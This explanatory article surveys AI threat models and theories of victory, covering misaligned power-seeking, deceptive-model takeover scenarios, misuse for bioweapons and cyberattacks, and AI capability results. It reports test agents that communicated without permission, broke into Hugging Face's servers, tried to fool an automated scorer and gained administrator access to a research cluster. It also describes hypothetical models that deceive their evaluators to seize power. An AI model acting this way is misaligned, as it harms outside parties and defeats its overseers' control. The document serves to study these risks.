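# Threat models for advanced AI and theories of victory for reducing the risk

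## What are threat models, intermediate goals and theories of victory?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. AI governance is the work of shaping the laws, norms and institutions under which people build and use AI. People in both fields who work on the worst outcomes, such as human extinction, rely on three ideas. A threat model describes the particular steps by which AI could lead to catastrophe. An intermediate goal is a nearer aim, such as removing one of those steps. A theory of victory describes a world in which the danger is over, and a plausible way to get there.

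AI-assisted biological weapons show how threat models, intermediate goals and theories of victory connect. In the basic threat model that Chin (2025) gives in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, an AI model is capable of helping to make such a weapon, someone releases the agent, and many people die. Before the release, a person who means harm has to get access to the model, so preventing that access could be an intermediate goal. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) suggest giving only vetted users access to dangerous capabilities. Success would lower the risk but not end it, since a thief could steal the model or a less careful company could release an equally capable one a year later. A theory of victory has to address those possibilities too. It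 might describe a world in which disease detection and vaccines stay permanently ahead of anything an attacker can make with AI, and explain who would build and maintain that lead.

The leading AI systems of late 2026 write and test software, work for hours on a task with little supervision, and find security flaws in computer systems. The companies that make them also use them in their own research. These abilities have grown quickly. *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025), finished in February 2025, described the hacking abilities of language models as rudimentary. Bales also noted that most people doubted that the AI of the day could cause a catastrophe on the largest scale; the worry was about systems of the coming years or decades. Two months later, Shah and colleagues found it plausible that powerful AI would exist by 2030.

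### Basic terms

Bales uses the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of "existential catastrophe": "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Extinction is the plainest case. Ord's other examples are an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship. Not every writer on AI risk sets the bar this high. Chin's "catastrophic risk" starts at several million deaths or a severe disruption of the global order, and includes existential risk. Shah and colleagues write of "severe harm", meaning incidents that significantly harm humanity. A pandemic that killed fifty million people would therefore be a catastrophe on Chin's definition, but not an existential one if civilisation recovered. Two experts who give different probabilities of "AI catastrophe" may simply have different thresholds in mind.

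Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that its developers or users did not intend. For engineering purposes, Shah and colleagues define it more narrowly, as a system knowingly causing harm against the developer's intent. Their example is a system that gives confident answers that pass human checks, even though it has learned that they are wrong. They use "knowingly" broadly, to cover an ingrained bias from training as well as outright deception, so a system can be misaligned under their definition without scheming.

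Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI with roughly the breadth of human ability. Google DeepMind's safety plan covers systems at least as good as the 99th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to later work. But Shah and colleagues see no fundamental barrier that would keep AI at the human level. This is a problem for safety because people find it hard to supervise a system more capable than they are, and harder as the gap widens.

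"Timelines" refers to how long it will be until AI reaches some stated level. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it, and people mostly disagree about how fast it will be. A fast takeoff could come from a feedback loop in which AI systems automate research, and that research produces more and better AI systems, which do still more research. Shah and colleagues take this loop seriously while also assuming that progress is roughly continuous, meaning that capabilities make no great leap when inputs such as computing power and research effort grow gradually. This assumption doesn't limit how quickly the inputs themselves might grow, so AI could pass through every intermediate level and still leave people very little time at each.

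Timelines and takeoff speed are strategic parameters, meaning uncertain features of the world that the choice of strategy depends on. *The longtermist AI governance landscape* (Clarke, 2022) gives two examples. If transformative AI is coming soon, slowly building a large field of experts looks less promising. If progress comes in jumps, only a few actors are likely to matter, and most of the value of governance lies in influencing them.

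### Intermediate goals and theories of victory

Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* defines an intermediate goal as one that is more specific and easier to act on than "reduce existential risk", but less so than any single intervention. It gives "develop cheaper malaria vaccines" as an example from global health at about the right level. In AI governance, "make advanced models hard to steal" would be an intermediate goal, and a security rule for one company's data centres would be an intervention that serves it. For the survey, the think tank wrote to 229 people with knowledge of the field in late 2022 and received 107 responses.

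The same survey asked respondents for their theory of victory, meaning the main high-level plan by which humanity could manage advanced AI and get good outcomes that last. Convergence Analysis, a research group, later divided the idea into an endgame and a strategy for reaching it. The endgame is a state of existential security, in which the risk from AI is negligible, either indefinitely or for long enough to plan the future carefully. Part of the group's case for using theories of victory is that work against one threat model can undermine work against another. For instance, putting all advanced AI inside a single guarded project might keep it from terrorists but also give the project's directors the means to seize power. People who describe the world they want to reach must at least consider this trade-off, which a list of dangers to avoid does not settle.

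The phrase "theory of victory" comes from military strategy. Colin Gray used it in the title of a 1979 article, *Nuclear Strategy: The Case for a Theory of Victory*, which criticised American planners for having no clear idea of what to do if deterrence failed. In *On Theories of Victory, Red and Blue* (2020), Brad Roberts argued for using it in planning against Russia and China. AI governance writers had adopted it by January 2022, when Clarke mentioned theories of victory as one way of dividing up the field.

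Roberts values theories of victory because they make explicit the causal logic between actions and outcomes, which strategists often leave unstated and therefore untested. This benefit applies to AI too, though the word "victory" fits less well. Roberts reports that some military planners already doubt the value of victory as a goal, and with AI there may be no enemy whose surrender would end the risk. In *Strategic Visions in AI Governance*, Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues prefer the term "strategic visions" for high-level views of how to get through the arrival of powerful AI safely.

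### What a threat model contains

In *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment*, Rohin Shah divides a threat model into a development model, which explains how people come to build a powerful AI system, and a risk model, which explains how that system then leads to existential catastrophe. He complains that researchers often have one without the other.

The utility maximiser is an imagined agent that always chooses whatever scores highest on some fixed measure of value. Its risk model is that the agent's plans lead it to seek power, resources and its own survival. This suggests remedies, such as building agents that optimise only mildly, or having the agent learn the right goal from human behaviour. But there is no account of how anyone would come to build such an agent, and Shah gives no estimate of how likely it is. Threat models that start from real techniques have the opposite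 gap. Deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from rewards, and training a network to predict text are both plausible routes to powerful AI, but neither description includes a way for things to go wrong, so researchers can't use it to work out what to fix.

Shah's own proposal combines the two halves. Developers train neural networks on diverse tasks, which gives the networks general skills. When the world changes (his example is a pandemic), the system uses its general reasoning to adapt and still has large effects, but it no longer does what people want. He thinks powerful AI will more likely than not come from networks of this kind, though he calls this debatable. Because the proposal has both halves, the remedies can be fairly concrete. Developers can choose training data that favours the right kind of generalisation, search deliberately for cases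 where it fails, or have the system fall back on a safe policy when conditions look unfamiliar.

Shah adds that both halves must concern the same AI. An argument is incomplete if it shows how companies will build a skilled assistant, and then how a relentless maximiser would destroy the world, without showing that the assistant would be such a maximiser. His slides end by acknowledging that the field lacked compelling examples of either half.

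Bales draws a different distinction. He calls a threat model conditional if its author assumes certain claims about the future without arguing that they are plausible. If the author does argue for their plausibility, the threat model is unconditional. Bales's own threat model, in which many separate harms from AI interact and add up to a catastrophe, is conditional. Its three main assumptions are that no single actor comes to dominate the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow with the help of AI tools, and that no AI agent pursues a goal without limit.

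The distinction affects what one can conclude about probability. Suppose, for illustration, that Bales's assumptions have a 40% chance of holding and that, if they hold, the catastrophe he describes has a 5% chance of happening. Its contribution to overall risk is then 0.4 × 0.05, or 2%, so quoting the 5% as the whole risk would overstate it. Someone who expects one company to pull far ahead of all others can accept every step of Bales's argument and still think the scenario improbable.

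Bales wants to treat AI the way NASA treats space missions, by looking for failures plausible enough to be worth investigating or guarding against, without trying to show that they will happen. This partly answers the charge of speculation, but NASA's engineers can test a valve and look up earlier flights, while nobody has records of earlier societies that built advanced AI. Bales also deliberately leaves aside the chance that AI helps defenders more than attackers. The method can show that a danger deserves attention, but it gives little help in ranking that danger against others.

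Chin objects that "threat modelling" is a cybersecurity term that implies a threat actor, while some risks from AI have no clear culprit, so he prefers "risk pathway modelling". Writers on AI safety mostly use "threat model" in a wider sense that includes risks without an attacker. For example, much of the harm in Bales's model does not come from an attacker.

### Ways of sorting the dangers

In 2019 most analysts divided the risks from AI into misuse, where a person uses the technology unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories direct attention to the last link in the causal chain, the malicious user or the faulty system, and leave out the damage technology can do by changing the situation in which people decide. Their example is the First World War. On one prominent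 interpretation, which historians still debate, Europe's interlocking railway timetables helped to bring the war about by forcing governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all, even though the trains worked and nobody misused them.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe called this third kind of risk structural. Under their test, a risk is structural if the danger would remain much the same even if one person or organisation had behaved differently. Better engineers and stricter punishments will not help much with such a risk, so the remedy has to change the incentives that everyone faces.

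Shah and colleagues divide the risks into four areas. They keep misuse and structural risks largely unchanged, and split the old category of accidents in two, according to whether the AI system knows it is acting against its developer's intent.

| Where the harm comes from | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| A person who uses AI to do harm | Misuse | Misuse |
| An AI system that knowingly acts against its developer's intent | Accident | Misalignment |
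| An AI system that causes harm without knowing it | Accident | Mistakes |
| Incentives and interactions among many parties | Structure | Structural risks |

The split is practical because the risks call for different responses. Ordinary safety engineering works well against mistakes, such as an AI agent overloading a power line because it does not know the line needs repair. Developers can test the system, introduce it in stages and keep it away from extreme stakes. Testing is less reassuring for a misaligned system, which may behave well only where people are looking, so Shah and colleagues borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider. Their plan covers only misuse and misalignment. They leave out mistakes, which they consider less likely to cause severe harm, and structural risks, which often need new norms or institutions that a developer cannot supply. This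 is a reasonable scope for a company, but it leaves much of the problem to governments and international bodies.

Many other classification schemes exist. Chin surveys many of them, finds the choice of categories "fairly subjective", and instead proposes describing each risk along seven dimensions, including intent and whether one or several agents are involved. Delaney and colleagues sort risks by outcome into takeover by misaligned AI, war arising from competition over AI, and concentration of power in a small group.

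None of these schemes separates its categories cleanly, as the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018 shows. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would make the crash an accident. Investigators later found, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the collision. Engineers had turned the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The crash was an accident with structural causes, which a regulator who looked only at the software would have missed.

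The word "accident" may be too mild for harm that results when people knowingly switch off a safety device. One reader commenting on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took it to mean that much of the existential risk from AI could come from negligence, which falls between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah replied that people do blame companies for accidents, as they blamed Boeing for the 737 MAX crashes, and that "structural" is the label that seems to excuse everyone.

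Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their own four areas can overlap and do not cover every risk. For example, a misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it smuggle out a copy of itself. The researchers would combine defences against misalignment, which restrict what the system can reach, with defences against misuse, which guard against the human accomplice.

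## How could AI systems take power from humans?

An AI takeover would mean AI systems gaining decisive power over humanity against its will. The usual argument that this could happen has four steps: companies build AI systems that can plan and understand what power makes possible, some of these systems pursue aims that nobody intended, they seek power because it helps with almost any aim, and people fail to stop them. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) examines each step and estimates how likely the whole sequence is.

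### Why an AI system might seek power

Carlsmith's argument concerns what he calls APS systems, which are advanced, planning and strategically aware. Advanced systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. Planning systems use a model of the world to choose and carry out actions in pursuit of an objective. Systems are strategically aware if that model represents fairly accurately what they could gain from power over people. An APS system need not be superintelligent, since it could qualify by excelling at a few of these tasks while doing badly at others.

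The argument that an AI system capable of planning would seek power depends on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will tend to adopt the same intermediate ones. Money and computing power, for instance, are useful both for curing a disease and for winning at chess. *Threat Model Literature Review*, a 2022 survey by DeepMind's safety team, covers accounts of how misaligned AI could cause an existential catastrophe. It gives the example of a system that ranks its plans by how many paperclips each would produce. Doing nothing would produce none, and spending its designers' money on paperclips would produce about a million before they noticed and switched it off. The system would make vastly more if it first secured resources and prevented a shutdown, so it chooses that plan.

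This reasoning applies only to goals that a system could achieve much better with more resources. A system that had to book one flight would gain little from owning a data centre. The DeepMind team also points out that the system's search is less likely to find a long, elaborate plan than a simple one, although some dangerous plans are simple.

Carlsmith thinks power-seeking would make AI unlike other hazardous technologies. Radioactive contamination, for example, is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to defeat the people cleaning it up. He puts less weight on a popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate humans now control, supposedly because humans are more intelligent. Chimpanzees are more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice. Chimpanzees also had no say in how humans evolved, whereas people will have a lot of say in how AI is built.

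People could use that influence to give AI systems safe aims, or to limit what the systems can do. Carlsmith considers several ways to do this and finds them all difficult. Developers could build systems that care only about the near future or handle only one narrow kind of task, but customers will pay for general systems that can manage long projects. Developers could also restrict a system to situations where they know it behaves well. This gets harder as the system becomes more capable, because it has more options in each situation.

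If a misaligned system is released anyway, Carlsmith thinks people may still be able to correct the mistake. A system that outperforms the best individual experts may still lose to large organisations that have well-behaved AI. It may need more computing power, which is hard to get when a chip factory costs billions of dollars, and governments and companies will be watching for suspicious activity. Early failures, such as an AI system stealing money, would probably lead to product recalls and new laws. People have held back from profitable or powerful technologies before. Nuclear accidents reduced the use of nuclear power in the United States, and ethical objections have largely prevented human cloning.

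Correction could fail if AI improved so quickly that nobody had time to learn from early failures. It could also fail if safe systems cost more or performed worse than risky ones, since careful developers would fall behind. A system with long-term aims might also behave well for years after its release, until it could successfully resist correction.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith turned the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, on the assumption that the earlier premises are true.

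| What happens by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
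| This power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith estimated a roughly 5% chance of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

His lowest probabilities are for aligned systems being much harder to build than misaligned ones and for the damage growing into total disempowerment. He expects ordinary testing to reveal many alignment problems before release, and the threat of liability to discourage companies from taking chances. He also notes that a trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, which is far short of humanity losing control of its future. If we assume that APS systems will be feasible and that companies will want them, multiplying the other four probabilities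 gives about 10%.

One objection is that multiplying many premises biases the result downwards. People are reluctant to call any claim 99% certain, so each extra premise lowers the total even when it is almost certainly true. They may also fail to fully assume the earlier premises when estimating the later ones. In a world where powerful AI is profitable and very hard to align, a trillion-dollar failure might be close to certain, and Carlsmith's 65% would be too low. Small errors in the probabilities also compound. If Carlsmith's probabilities were all ten points too low (with the last one capped at 100%), the right answer would be about 13%. If they were all ten points too high, it would be under 2%.

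Carlsmith replies that an argument with few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also tried a version with only three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), aligning them is much harder than building attractive misaligned ones (35%), and the misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe (20%). The product is again about 5%. He admits this is a weak test, because he was already used to his first answer. He accepts another part of the objection, that a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false. For instance, somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, with no strong incentive. He therefore treats 5% as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two.

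The better reason to use the six premises is that they help people find where they disagree. Suppose two readers accept all of Carlsmith's numbers except the one for alignment difficulty. One puts it at 80% and gets a total risk of about 10%, while the other puts it at 10% and gets 1.3%. They now know that they should discuss alignment rather than timelines. The total deserves much less trust. When Carlsmith entered his low and high guesses for each premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he says his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

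*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) separates two claims that Carlsmith's premise about alignment combines. The first is that some capable AI systems will develop misaligned goals, and the second is that some of these systems will seek power to achieve them. The distinction matters because cheating at a task is good evidence that an AI system is misaligned but may be no evidence that it seeks power.

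### How training could produce the wrong aims

The DeepMind team traces misaligned aims to two technical causes. One is specification gaming, in which developers reward the wrong thing and the system learns to exploit the mistake. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a well-known example, in which an AI agent playing a boat-racing game learned to collect the same targets repeatedly and never finish the course. The game awarded points for collecting targets, so the agent's score was a poor measure of racing.

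In goal misgeneralisation, the rewards are correct but the system learns an aim that matches them only in training. Suppose developers train an agent to collect a coin in a video game, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent may learn to run to the right instead, and nobody notices until the coin is moved and the agent skilfully runs past it. The developers needed more varied levels or a way to find out what the agent had learned. More accurate scoring would not have helped, because every score in training was already accurate.

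The DeepMind survey covers ten accounts of how such failures could become a catastrophe. In eight of them, a misaligned system causes the catastrophe by seeking power. Five of these eight involve both specification gaming and goal misgeneralisation, two involve mainly goal misgeneralisation, and one involves specification gaming. In the other two accounts, specification gaming leads to harm through the interaction of many AI systems, and no single system has to seek power.

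Cohen and colleagues wrote the account that relies on specification gaming alone. They imagine an agent rewarded for keeping a room at a certain temperature. It can observe the reward only through a thermometer, so a capable agent could discover that only the reading matters and take control of the thermometer. They argue that a sufficiently advanced agent would take catastrophic actions to protect its reward. The DeepMind team thinks this last step needs more argument, and points out that the account simply assumes the agent wants to maximise its reward.

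Nate Soares's account depends mainly on goal misgeneralisation. He expects an AI system's abilities to extend suddenly to many new fields, while the training that kept its behaviour safe fails to carry over. He supports this by analogy with human evolution, which favoured people who had descendants but produced people who kept pursuing other things even after they understood this. The DeepMind team replies that developers can try to instil a lasting goal, which evolution did not do, and that machine learning had so far shown little sign of such sudden jumps.

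### Two accounts of a takeover

Ajeya Cotra's 2022 account follows an AI model she calls Alex. Its developers first train it to predict a wide range of data, then reward it when human evaluators approve of its work. Cotra assumes that companies are racing to build powerful AI, that this training method is enough to produce it, and that the companies take only basic safety measures. Alex becomes a creative planner with long-term goals. It also learns that it is an AI model in training and what its evaluators look for. It then earns the highest scores by appearing safe while deceiving the evaluators whenever deception scores better than honesty. The company releases many copies of Alex to automate research. As human control weakens, the copies have more to gain from seizing power than from continuing to please people.

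This account is a conditional threat model in Bales's sense with respect to the training method, though Cotra does argue that the racing and the weak safety effort are plausible. Its most disputed step is the deception. An honest model and a deceptive one would behave identically in training, so there has to be some reason to expect the deceptive one. Evan Hubinger compares the possible models to people who follow the Bible for different reasons. A model like Jesus Christ already wants what God wants. One like Martin Luther wants to obey and studies the text to find out how, while one like Blaise Pascal obeys only to stay out of hell. Hubinger thinks training is most likely to produce a model like Pascal, because making a model's existing aim long-term is a smaller change than giving it exactly the right aim. The DeepMind team considers this argument useful but not very rigorous. The argument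 assumes, for example, that the model becomes highly competent before it understands its own situation.

Paul Christiano's account has no single Alex. In the second of the two stories in his *What Failure Looks Like*, companies and governments train many AI systems for many purposes, and some of the systems end up seeking influence. Training doesn't remove this tendency, because a system with little influence can best gain more by doing what its overseers want. People probably learn about the problem from visible disasters, such as an AI-run company stealing the money it manages. By then they depend on AI too heavily to give it up. Later, in a period of crisis, one system's failure changes conditions for all the others, and a chain of failures follows from which humanity can't recover. (Christiano's first story describes a more gradual loss of human influence, which the DeepMind team reads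 as possible without any power-seeking.)

The two accounts imply different precautions. If Cotra is right, the most important work is to change how developers train models and to find ways to check models' motives, since good behaviour proves little about them. On Christiano's account, it would also help to keep people in charge of critical systems, so that one failure could not spread to all of them. The DeepMind team asks why governments would not do this anyway, for instance by requiring human decision-makers in the military. Christiano does not describe which systems fail, or how, in enough detail to answer that question.

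### Degrees of loss of control

Many AI failures involve some loss of control but fall far short of a takeover. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at Apollo Research, found that existing definitions of "loss of control" differ on how intelligent the AI has to be and whether people can ever regain control. They collected twelve scenarios and placed them on two scales, severity (how many people the event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop).

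The researchers call the mildest events deviations. These cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain, and their economic damage falls below the US government's threshold for an event of national scale. Bounded loss of control causes great damage, but people can still contain it, with difficulty and perhaps at enormous cost. Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, and their example is human extinction.

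Stix and colleagues say the boundaries are rough, and they used economic impact as a stand-in for both scales. They also left out human disempowerment because its effects are so uncertain. This is an awkward gap, since Carlsmith's argument centres on an outcome in which humanity may survive but has permanently lost power. Stix and colleagues also conclude that even if researchers solved alignment completely, an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control in a society that had given AI systems enough access and authority.

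### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each had to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents with weaker safeguards than it uses in its public products, and intended them to work in isolation.

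About 1,200 of the agents found an unauthorised way to communicate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. By the afternoon of 11 July about 700 agents had joined an attack on the company. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained what OpenAI describes as limited private data. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI's security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 19 July, the same day that agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

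Many of the test's tasks were broken. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The agents soon worked out how to produce the right flags without breaking into anything. But some had read the paper describing the test and concluded that an automated scorer would also check how they got the flags. Most of the attack on Hugging Face was an attempt to learn how this scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check this, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags.

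METR, which evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. They studied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. They used AI to read the transcripts and labelled the apparent motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour for recruitment. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent motive for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
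|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to a task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials in general | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the software under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

METR did not have time to check these labels carefully, and warns that the AI doing the analysis sometimes judged the agents too favorably. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove confidential details, although METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions.

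OpenAI's findings suggest that both technical causes in the DeepMind survey played a part. Specification gaming occurred in a training run that contributed to the main model involved, in which complex forms of cheating were rewarded and became more common. OpenAI believes that the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together. This looks more like misgeneralisation, in which a useful habit carries over into a setting where it is forbidden.

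The incident is strong evidence that capable agents will take serious unauthorised actions without any human telling them to. Of the 533 agents that had been using the main communication channel for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and joined anyway. One stopped because it had no permission to run code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO". A few refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

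There is much less evidence that the agents wanted power. They were mostly trying to pass a test, and they sought access to other computers to do so. One of the main coordinators appears to have lost interest in Hugging Face when the search turned up nothing that would help, whereas an agent that valued access for its own sake would be expected to stay interested. However, METR notes that this agent's transcript ends soon afterwards. The agents also tried to make their work look legitimate, but in every case METR saw, they reasoned about fooling the automated scorer, not people.

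This is only partly reassuring, because Carlsmith's argument does not require an AI system to want power for its own sake. An agent that breaks into a company's servers to pass a test has taken a small step of the kind instrumental convergence predicts. OpenAI found that some agents went further, and that they stopped considering their own tasks and collected credentials and access that might be useful to the group. The incident still falls far short of Carlsmith's later premises. No agent is known to have sought lasting control over people, the damage was nowhere near a trillion dollars, and the companies contained the incident. It would probably count as a deviation in Stix and colleagues' terms.

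The investigators disagree with some readers about how alarming this is. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026), one of METR's investigators, wrote that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating publicly known six months earlier. She expects AI agents to be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company within about six months. In her scenario, the agents in such an operation recruit newer and more capable models while the company hands over more of its work to AI, until the group controls the development of future systems. By then, governments and armies may depend on those systems too. A reader commenting on her post suggested a simpler description, in which the agents were trying very hard to finish their task and found communication and concealment useful for that.

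The reader's description better fits what the agents did, but it doesn't rule out Cotra's forecast, since a sufficiently capable agent might also find that controlling its developer helps it finish a task. Her "50%" is a personal impression, and nobody has a way to measure the distance to a takeover. Unlike Alex in her 2022 account, which looks safe to its evaluators and waits, these agents discussed their cheating openly in reasoning that people could read. Cotra acknowledges that they were not trying very hard to be sneaky. In one respect the incident is closer to Christiano's story of systems failing together, because agents with different tasks adopted one another's goals.

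Better safeguards might have prevented all of this. OpenAI later found that its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same test when they ran with the instructions and software used for ChatGPT. It also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI produced these results itself, with hindsight, and its agreement with METR did not cover the safeguards.

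The investigation also did not cover whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced their behaviour. METR says that answering these questions would require independent researchers to run the models themselves and search the training data for similar behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. More thorough studies would remove parts of the training data and see how a model's behaviour changed. METR could not run the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the attack.

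## How could people use AI to cause a catastrophe or seize power?

An AI system that does exactly what its user asks can still lead to a catastrophe if the user wants one. There are two main threat models of this kind. In one, AI gives many people the means to kill on a huge scale, and eventually one of them does. In the other, AI helps a few already powerful people, such as a head of government or the chief executive of an AI company, take control of a country.

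Limiting who can use advanced AI lowers the risk that someone releases a deadly virus, but it can make a coup easier. Suppose that one person in a million would release such a virus in a given year if they could make one. If 10,000 people have the ability, there is about a 1% chance that someone does it that year. If a million people have it, the chance is about 63%. People planning a coup, however, gain most from AI that nobody else has. If they run the company that builds it, limits on outside users won't stop them and will leave everyone else less able to resist.

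### Biological weapons

Someone who wants to make a biological weapon has to learn how to produce it, obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work and release the result without alerting the authorities. AI is most obviously useful for learning and planning. Since 2024, the best models have outscored people with biology PhDs on a private test of knowledge run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. Models can also suggest why an experiment has failed. But they can't supply materials, and people learn much laboratory skill by practice and find it hard to put into words.

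*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had to work out the methods themselves. Their tasks modelled the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence, but they worked with a harmless virus used in gene therapy.

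The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further through the tasks they didn't finish. After pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval was 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made no difference or may have more than doubled the success rate.

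The trial is weak evidence about the main measure because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the much lower rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time. They also provided the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. A real attacker would have to arrange the laboratory and materials and join the steps together, so even the few who succeeded did not show that they could make a weapon.

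The models were also more than a year old by late 2026. Participants started with systems such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only for the last two weeks or so. Some of the models' problems may have shrunk since then. For example, they often gave wrong genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer tools designed for biology make fewer such errors. Other problems may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

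AISI has reported a larger effect. Non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus with AI as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI also said that novices in its internal studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI. The fivefold figure does not contradict the trial, because it measures planning, whereas Hong and colleagues found that most people who tried to carry out the work failed. The bigger gap in the evidence concerns people with some scientific training, who may gain more from AI than novices do because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions. There are fewer of them, but they start much closer to being able to make a weapon.

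### Cyberattacks

Hackers can do most of their work through a computer, so AI can take over more of it. An AI agent can search for flaws, write tools to exploit them and use one compromised machine to reach another. AISI tests whether models can put these steps together by having them attack simulated networks, called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on a small company network that would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, as AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes. A later version of Mythos also completed Cooling Tower, a range that includes industrial equipment, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

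Both networks had weak defences, so AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it. The table compares their number of successful runs, reported in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, with the earlier results.

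| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

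In Zero Energy, the models had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, with no hints about how to do it. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, many criminal groups could afford hundreds of attempts, if they could get a model like this without its safeguards.

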